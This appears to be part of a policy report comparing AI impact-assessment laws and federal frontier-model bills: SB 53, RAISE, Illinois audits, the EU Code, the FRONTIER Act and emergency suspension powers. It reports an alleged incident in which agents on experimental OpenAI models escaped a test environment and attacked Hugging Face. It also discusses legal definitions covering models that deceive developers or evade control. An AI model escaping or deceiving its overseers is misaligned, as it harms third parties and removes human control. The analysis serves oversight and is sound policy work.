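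Both reports cover inventories that agencies compiled before the first memorandum took effect, so they do not measure compliance with either memorandum. But they point to incomplete inventories as a more basic problem than poor assessments. An agency cannot assess AI systems it does not know it has, and an auditor who starts from the agency's list will miss the same systems. Identifying frontier models should be easier, because there are few developers and each knows when it is training a large model.

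### The dentist and the general-purpose model

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objects to the whole approach in his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, which uses Colorado's 2024 law as its example. He grants that an assessment can make sense for older kinds of AI. For example, a bank might train a model to predict who will repay a loan, using past lending records that may reflect decades of discrimination. The bank knows what the model is for, and the project is slow and expensive anyway, so Ball thinks a little extra bureaucracy to make the bank check for bias would not do much harm.

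Ball then imagines a dentist with a small practice who tries a powerful new chatbot, hoping to automate invoices and routine forms. She gives it sample paperwork and a few made-up patient records. It completes the forms within seconds and soon designs a system that would cut the office's paperwork by 80 percent. In less than a minute it has also, without being asked, predicted patients' future dental needs and proposed a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent.

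The dentist probably needs an impact assessment because the new prices could affect what patients pay for health care. The assessment must begin with the system's purpose and "intended use cases", and she has very little idea what the system can do. She could find out by using it in her practice for a while, but she must write the assessment first. Ball calls this a Catch-22. He expects larger firms to respond by centralising every decision about AI, forbidding staff to experiment and keeping to an approved plan for too long. He would exempt general-purpose models entirely and limit the law to intentional discrimination.

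The example overstates what Colorado's law would have required. The dentist could have explored the chatbot as Ball describes without an assessment, because a test with invented records doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Filling in invoices would probably not have counted as a consequential decision either. The pricing model would have needed an assessment, but even there the law exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees, on conditions that included not training the system on their own data. The objection has more force for a larger business, such as a regional chain of clinics.

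One of Ball's readers replied in a comment under the essay that it is itself irresponsible to change a business so much with a system that the owner does not understand and has no particular reason to trust. On this view, the assessment stops the dentist at the right moment, because she should not yet be charging patients by a pricing model if she cannot state what it is for or how it treats different patients. She could easily state a narrower use, such as drafting insurance forms for a receptionist to check. The reader allowed that an impact assessment might be a particularly bad way to impose a check, but thought that requiring no check was also bad.

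The reply seems right about the pricing model, but it doesn't answer all of Ball's objection. People discover many good uses of a general-purpose model by trying things, often in small steps and on real work. If every step that touches a consequential decision needs a new document, some useful steps will not happen. How many is unknown, because Colorado repealed the law before it could have any of the effects Ball predicted.

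In Johnson and Heidari's classroom study, half of the teams assessed an AI agent whose users could choose any purpose, and the other half assessed the same technology as a tool for interviewing job applicants. With all three forms, students in the first group complained that parts did not apply to a general-purpose product. The complaint was most common with Canada's form, which has a section on the particular decision the system will support. This supports Ball on the developer's position, since a company that releases a general-purpose model cannot sensibly complete a form about one use. It supports him less on the dentist, who, like the second group, has a specific use to assess once she picks a task.

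Regulators have partly avoided the Catch-22. OMB's 2025 memorandum lets agencies run small, time-limited pilots without meeting all of the usual requirements, provided that the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. This lets an agency learn what a system does before it has to describe a permanent use. Colorado's replacement law exempts general-purpose chat tools, as Ball wanted, but only if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use, so a company that sets up the same model to screen job applicants is still covered.

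These arrangements place the duty to assess on whoever chooses the use, which is sensible when that is a bank, a clinic or a government department. They cannot do much about deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital's network will not complete an impact assessment, and the hospital has no say in whether the model is used. Only the developer could assess that risk before release, and it would have to do so without knowing who the user will be.

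## What frontier AI laws already require before release

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make developers assess some of the risks of their own frontier models. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Under each law, covered developers must put an assessment in writing around the time of release, but they mostly choose their own tests, and they also decide how much risk is too much.

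### California's framework and report

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) relies on two documents. The first is a safety framework that covers all of a large developer's frontier models. The law's text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

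The second document is a transparency report, due before or upon the release of each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, including the model's languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps it took under the framework.

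The definition of catastrophic risk greatly limits what these assessments cover. The model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. If a criminal directed a model step by step to break into a hospital's network, the attack would probably fall outside all three categories, however much damage it did.

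Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no public report. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a model because an assessment turns out badly. A company that has promised in its framework not to release a model above some threshold would break the law by doing so, and could face a civil penalty under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not require it to publish them before the release,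 so on its face the law lets a company relax a threshold, release the model and explain the change several weeks later.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this. The two states' frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as fully so. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act in March 2026, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" it. The difference could matter because New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. That office must also agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use.

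New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office that receives it does not judge whether a model is safe.

The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, but the final deal dropped this condition, according to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An early draft also required third-party evaluation. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Both states now require only that developers disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators.

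Illinois kept an outside check in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. That version lets the developer pay for the audit but not make the payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

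Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these reviews "safety audits of frontier AI models", which may suggest more than they will provide. The audit is also annual, so a developer could release a model months before an auditor examined how it had decided to do so.

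### The European model report

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. Their developers must evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply to smaller models than the American laws cover, and the European Commission can designate additional models directly.

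Most of the procedure is in the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory normally sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before placing the model on the European market. The report covers the model, tests, remaining risks and safeguards. It must also explain why the developer is proceeding, including why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. No American state requires this last part.

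Signatories also agree not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, but they set the criteria for acceptability themselves. The AI Office can ask questions about the report but does not have to approve it. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act does not require third-party evaluation, though signatories to the Code are expected to use it in many cases. The public may see less than in California, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

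| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | catastrophic risks | the same | the same | wider systemic risks |
| Deadline | by release | by release | by release; audits yearly from 2028 | normally before release (Code) |
| Assessor | developer | developer | developer, then an auditor of compliance | developer, often with outside evaluators (Code) |
| Readers | public gets summaries; state gets internal-use summaries | the same | the same, plus published audit reports | AI Office gets the full report; public gets a summary at most |
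| Bad result | may release unless its own framework forbids it | the same | the same | signatory must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable; Commission can intervene |

### What NEPA has and these laws lack

Like NEPA, the state laws require a written analysis and its publication. They also require a new report after a substantial modification, although developers decide what counts as substantial and explain how in their frameworks. Unlike NEPA, the state laws cover little except worst cases, which NEPA lets agencies leave out.

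The most important omission is a comparison of alternatives. A transparency report has no counterpart to the smaller resorts considered at Sandy Butte. It covers one model, which the developer has usually decided to release by the time anyone reads it. The developer does not have to compare a general release with a delay, access for selected partners only, or keeping the model inside the company. The European reasons for proceeding come closest, but a company can justify its choice without seriously examining any other.

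None of the four regimes requires a developer to publish a draft and invite comments. Federal agencies traditionally did this under NEPA, but its current rules generally let them skip the draft too.

Cumulative effects are missing as well. In environmental law, these are the combined effects of an action and other past or expected ones, such as the depletion of groundwater by many wells. Suppose criminals used a model in a thousand separate intrusions, each costing the victim $2 million. The losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the states' threshold. A federal bill omits the words "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

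The state laws close one gap in the comparison between a model's risks and those that would exist without it. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger because a competitor's model gives the same help.

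None of the three states counts effects on jobs, schools, discrimination or public debate as catastrophic risks. The EU's definition is broader, and CSIS lists large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm among its concerns. A European model report is still much narrower than the OTA's studies of how a technology might change society.

### How much a report has to tell its readers

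A large company could plausibly cover every item on California's list in a one-page report with little detail. It would give the seven basic facts and say that it tested the model for help with weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control. It would add that no result crossed a threshold in its framework, that an outside firm ran some of the hacking tests, and that it applied the safeguards its framework prescribes.

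A reader would learn which dangers the company says it tested for and that it claims none exceeded its own limits. These disclosures have some value because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But the reader would not learn how close the model came to a threshold, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, or whether they tested the version that customers received. The company must disclose the extent of the outside firm's involvement, but not whether the firm agreed with its conclusions.

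Developers can publish far more than SB 53 requires, and the law lets them include the required information in a system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model. But the legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry. A long system card may therefore reflect a company's own habits more than the law's requirements.

### California's suit against OpenAI

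California's most prominent case so far concerns models in testing, for which SB 53 required no public report. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of an escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

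California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes to its business practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

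The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law can also reach practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 may still be relevant. But the July attack does not clearly qualify as a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 requires developers to report to the state. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

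In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the stage at which the July attack happened.

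New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet. The European Commission gained the power to enforce duties on general-purpose models only in August 2026, a year after those duties began, so it has had little time to bring cases.

### A first layer, or the developers' own standard

Supporters can fairly describe these laws as a first layer. CSIS compared nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Companies had already accepted much of this voluntarily, but voluntary promises are easy to abandon. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its published framework. California deliberately chose a modest law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee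 described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. This approach also fits Froomkin's case for starting with disclosure.

One objection to these laws is that developers largely set the standard by which the state judges them. Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement helps to explain why the requirements stay close to existing industry practice, though it doesn't make the laws bad, since the companies know things that legislators need to know. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of its own choosing and found only partial or vague alignment.

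The legal duty to follow a framework can also discourage a company from writing a demanding one. If a company promises to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a weapons test, a prosecutor can check whether it kept the promise, but there is much less to check if another company promises only "appropriate safeguards". The more cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk, although both have published a framework.

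The objection describes the current laws better than the defence does, although regulators could change that. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to define what it means to describe a safeguard "in detail", and so set a minimum that developers did not choose. Without such a minimum, the Illinois auditors in 2028 will mostly be checking whether companies kept the promises they chose to make.

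## Publishing an assessment or needing approval

The American state laws leave the decision to release a model with its developer, but the federal government has overruled a developer at least once. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Congress has still not passed a law on suspending frontier models. Several federal proposals would specify what a developer must do before releasing a model and who may stop the release.

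### What a developer would have to do first

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a framework under which a developer can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order imposes no duty on developers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the order says the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials therefore cannot use the framework to delay a model's release.

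The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make publication compulsory nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a model, much as California does. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could send the report to the government and publish it later. These rules would not make release depend on what the report contains.

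The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses. The IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months. The reporting deadlines are not tied to model releases, so a developer could release a model between two reports. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO decides that a change to a model has invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

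When an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A developer that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Under the bill, a developer that answers on time but leaves its safeguards unchanged faces no such penalty, although the department's rules might require corrections in some circumstances.

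Senators Hawley and Blumenthal propose compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no pass mark, although it sounds like an approval requirement. The department tests the system and gives the developer a formal report on the risks, but the text does not forbid the developer from deploying after a bad report. The bill also does not specify when a developer has participated for long enough to go ahead, so a strict department could hold a model back for months, while a lenient one could accept a few files as participation.

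OpenAI proposed something similar in a blueprint for federal law published in June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, would evaluate models before release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block the release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring approval. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical,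 biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to license AI companies as well as check their models. Broadband Breakfast reports that her framework for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

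| Proposal | Before release | Who could stop a model | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | developer may offer up to 30 days' access | nobody | signed 2 June |
| FRONTIER Act | published report | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | in House committees; sponsor revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | testing and disclosure | federal judge, at Commerce's request | circulated privately in October |
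| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | participation in federal testing | nobody, on the strength of a bad result | referred to Senate committee in 2025 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of up to 60 days | NSA, through its recommendations, if it meets the deadline | referred to House committees |
| National AI Charter Act | company charter; federal tests of high-risk systems | federal inspectors, in an emergency | framework |

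### Suspending a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The provisional order could last at most 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing within the first ten. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and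 the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the suspension needed renewal.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Orders cover modified and derived models unless they provide otherwise, so a developer could not avoid one by retraining the model or using it to train another. They also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer break them. But an order would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded published weights and was not acting with the developer, so an order issued after the weights were published would come too late to contain the model.

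The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that carries a material risk of catastrophe. A court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close, but Congress could remove the doubt with a clearer definition.

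A draft bill from Anthropic would leave the decision to a judge. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing it to lawmakers, according to CNA. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

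Both measures would prevent other federal officials from suspending models on their own authority. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill applies that limit to the president too. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. The limit covers only actions based substantially on that risk, so an official who relied on a different ground, such as export controls, might avoid it.

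The June suspension helps explain why companies and legislators want such a clause. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the suspension the "Fable incident", after one of Anthropic's models, and argued that it showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to deal with the national security risks of advanced AI. LawAI was then reviewing the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released before the FRONTIER Act. It thought the draft should not pass as written, but that a version with somewhat stronger federal powers and narrower limits on state law would be an excellent first step.

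Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to give Anthropic a preliminary basis for the suspension and the conditions for lifting it, and to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, except on claims that the law is unconstitutional. A suspension of under three weeks could begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence justified it. It could even end before the Secretary decided on the developer's request for a hearing. Anthropic's draft would protect developers much better, but the government might lose days persuading a judge while a dangerous model stayed in use.

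### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

For a model that is unsafe but not an emergency, the FRONTIER Act relies on the IVO to judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An outsider would therefore do the weighing, whereas NEPA lets an agency decide for itself whether other values outweigh environmental damage. This is an advance on a rule that only requires a description of the risks.

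The comparison is roughly between expected benefits and expected losses. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that catastrophe is below 2 percent. An assessor who puts the probability at 0.5 percent gets an expected loss of $5 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who puts it at 4 percent gets $40 billion and rejects them. Nobody has the data to tell which of them is right, so the result is mostly a judgement about one number, though the formula can make it look like a calculation.

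The bill also covers a wider range of benefits than risks. All of a model's anticipated benefits seem to count, including better software and cheaper tutoring, but the only risk that counts is catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. Widespread fraud or lost jobs would not count against a model.

Another weakness is that the test compares totals. Suppose the expected loss in the example above is $15 billion, and a $10 million filter would cut it to $5 billion. The model passes without the filter, because $20 billion is more than $15 billion. The assessor could therefore hardly call the filter "necessary" to meet the standard, even though it would reduce the expected loss by 1,000 times its cost. A rule that required every safeguard worth more than it costs would include the filter.

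The test also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A developer and its customers would receive many of the benefits, while the victims of an attack might never have used the model. It is also unclear how to count a model's benefits when a competitor already sells one almost as good. The benefits are large if the assessor counts everything customers do with the new model, but may be small if it counts only the improvement over the competitor's product.

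Even so, some kind of balancing is hard to avoid. A rule that allowed no risk of catastrophe would probably keep every highly capable model off the market, including ones that help defend hospitals from hackers. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they do it for a stated use and with clinical trials, and a general-purpose model has neither. A more workable approach might set a maximum tolerable risk and consider benefits only for models below it. Someone would still have to choose the maximum, but high profits could not justify approving a very dangerous model.

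As introduced, the bill also leaves a gap between its two standards. If a model failed the benefit test but posed no imminent risk, an IVO could publicly condemn its safeguards, but the developer could keep selling it. Trahan's revision, which she outlined on 19 November, would close much of that gap by letting federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also expand independent verification and set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

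### When the government misses its deadline

Both the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the government has not finished its review in time. NEPA has no such rule. If an agency misses the two-year deadline for a pipeline's impact statement, the applicant must keep waiting for approval.

If a developer may release its model when the agency misses a deadline, the agency cannot block the model by doing nothing. It is reasonable to worry about such delay, because officials would be blamed for approving a model that helped to cause a disaster but would get little credit for approving a useful one, so delay is the safest course for them personally. A deadline also lets a company plan its launch.

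The drawback is that the review is only as strong as the agency's staffing. Khan makes this point about CAISI, which would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release before the requirement had much force. For example, suppose the NSA had one team able to review a model in 30 days, and four developers submitted models in the same week. Even with every extension granted, the team would finish the first model on day 30 and the second on day 60, and the other two could go on sale unexamined. A legislature could therefore make a mandatory review optional in effect by underfunding the reviewers, without voting to change the requirement.

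Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations cannot fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. Government assessment would still depend on Congress paying for the staff.

If the review period starts when the developer first files its papers, a company gains from sending an incomplete file and answering questions slowly. Starting it only when the reviewers have working access and full documents would remove that incentive. Congress could also let models that show no worrying capability in early tests proceed once the deadline passes, and allow the agency to ask a court for more time on the rest. This would keep pressure on officials to finish on time while preventing the most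 dangerous models from getting through because the agency was too busy to review them.

### Years for a pipeline, weeks for a model

Opponents of AI impact statements often cite NEPA's delays. The Council on Environmental Quality's 2020 study found that statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took an average of four and a half years from the notice of intent to the decision, which matches Saren's figure. The median was three and a half years, and a quarter took more than six. Final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. These figures predate the two-year deadline.

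People disagree about how much of this time NEPA itself causes. Critics blame the law for the defensive writing that Karkkainen described. Defenders reply that the total includes time when the applicant is changing its design or looking for money, when officials are deciding on permits under other laws, and when a short-staffed agency is working on something else. Many projects would have had these delays without NEPA. Defenders can also point out that most reviews end quickly with a categorical exclusion.

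Elapsed time cannot settle this argument, because nobody can observe the same projects without NEPA. It can overstate the law's effect, for the reasons the defenders give, but it can also understate it, because it excludes work that an agency does before it publishes the notice and projects that investors abandoned because they expected a long review. A strict deadline could even shorten the measured time by encouraging agencies to do more of the work before publishing the notice.

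For frontier AI, the causes matter more than the average. Conflicts with other permits would be rare, because most training and release needs no permit. A shortage of expert staff would be almost certain. Defensive writing would follow if courts could overturn an inadequate review.

A delay that a pipeline company can survive might make an AI model obsolete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the lead in capability changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about 15 times during a two-year review and more than 30 times during a review of four and a half years. A 30-day review would last about three-fifths of the usual time in the lead, and a 60-day review would outlast it. Even the Gottheimer–Lawler timetable could therefore take up all of a company's time in the lead if the review began only when the model was otherwise ready to sell.

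Reviewers could start earlier, while the developer finishes its own tests or offers the model to a few partners, which would make the added delay much shorter than 30 days. The executive order's voluntary framework places government access before that partner stage. A rule that delayed every leading developer equally would also leave their ranking largely unchanged. It would mainly hurt customers, who would get a useful model a month late, and any developer whose competitors the rule did not cover. Frequent updates are a bigger problem, because a company that substantially modified its model every month could be under review for most of the year.

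### The case for and against approval

Disclosure takes little time, and Khan thinks Congress could put it into effect faster than any other part of OpenAI's blueprint, because developers already publish frameworks and reports that a law could use as templates. It also works with imperfect measurements, since readers can disagree with a test and say why. But a report published at the same time as the model comes too late to stop the release. If it shows that the model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, people who would misuse that help already have access to it by the time anyone can object.

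Requiring approval has its clearest advantage over disclosure when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If the model stays on the developer's computers, an emergency order may be enough. This difference is a good reason to require approval for publishing weights even in a system that otherwise relies on disclosure. Doing so also fits Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions.

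Once an agency can withhold approval, companies have more reason to influence it. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is permanently open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Public consultation on each change would help, but the blueprint doesn't include it. An NSA review would raise a similar problem, because outsiders could see little of the evidence or the bargaining over recommendations.

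Politicians can also put pressure on the reviewer. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before it forced the company to suspend its models. This doesn't prove that the suspension was political, and there may have been a serious security reason for it. But a company on bad terms with an administration would have reason to distrust a system that lets a cabinet secretary stop its main product for 45 days without involving a judge. That is a point in favour of Anthropic's draft, though Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

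Large companies can absorb the cost of a review more easily than small ones. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier market. How much a review requirement protects incumbents depends on where the law sets its threshold and who pays. The FRONTIER Act limits this protection by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest developers. Jayapal's framework seems more likely to favor incumbents, because a company worth $1 billion would need Congress's approval, and a start-up can reach that valuation long before it can match OpenAI's lobbying.

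Requiring approval may also conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop someone from publishing until an official consents. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled, and the argument that it does looks stronger for published weights than for a commercial service. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court ruling. If judges applied that precedent to AI, Anthropic's draft would fit it best. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be more vulnerable because they postpone ordinary court review. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, as saying in March that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated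 for risk may invite legal challenge".

The lack of an agreed standard is the hardest problem. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors), and Khan adds that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", though several of its provisions depend on the term. Definitions can take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report. Without a standard for approval, a reviewer has to decide case by case, which makes regulatory capture and lawsuits more likely.

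The Hawley–Blumenthal bill deals with this sensibly by starting with testing. The Department of Energy would test models first and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But until Congress acted on the recommendation, a model could do badly in every test and still go on sale. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would cover that interval, since it is easier to agree that a particular model is an immediate danger than to write a general definition of safety.

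### Where the bills stand

None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026. If a bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on separate Senate talks between Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. Their draft would require developers to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators disagreed over who would test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. They had published no text by mid-September.

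The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may advance her revision in the House without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. Trahan's version would let stricter state laws survive, which would remove industry's main gain from the bill. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. At the end of November, she had released a summary but not the full text.

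Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down, could still veto a bill backed only by Democrats. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trahan can probably pass her revision through the House without Obernolte, but it will likely need either Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes to become law.

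## Which event should trigger a review

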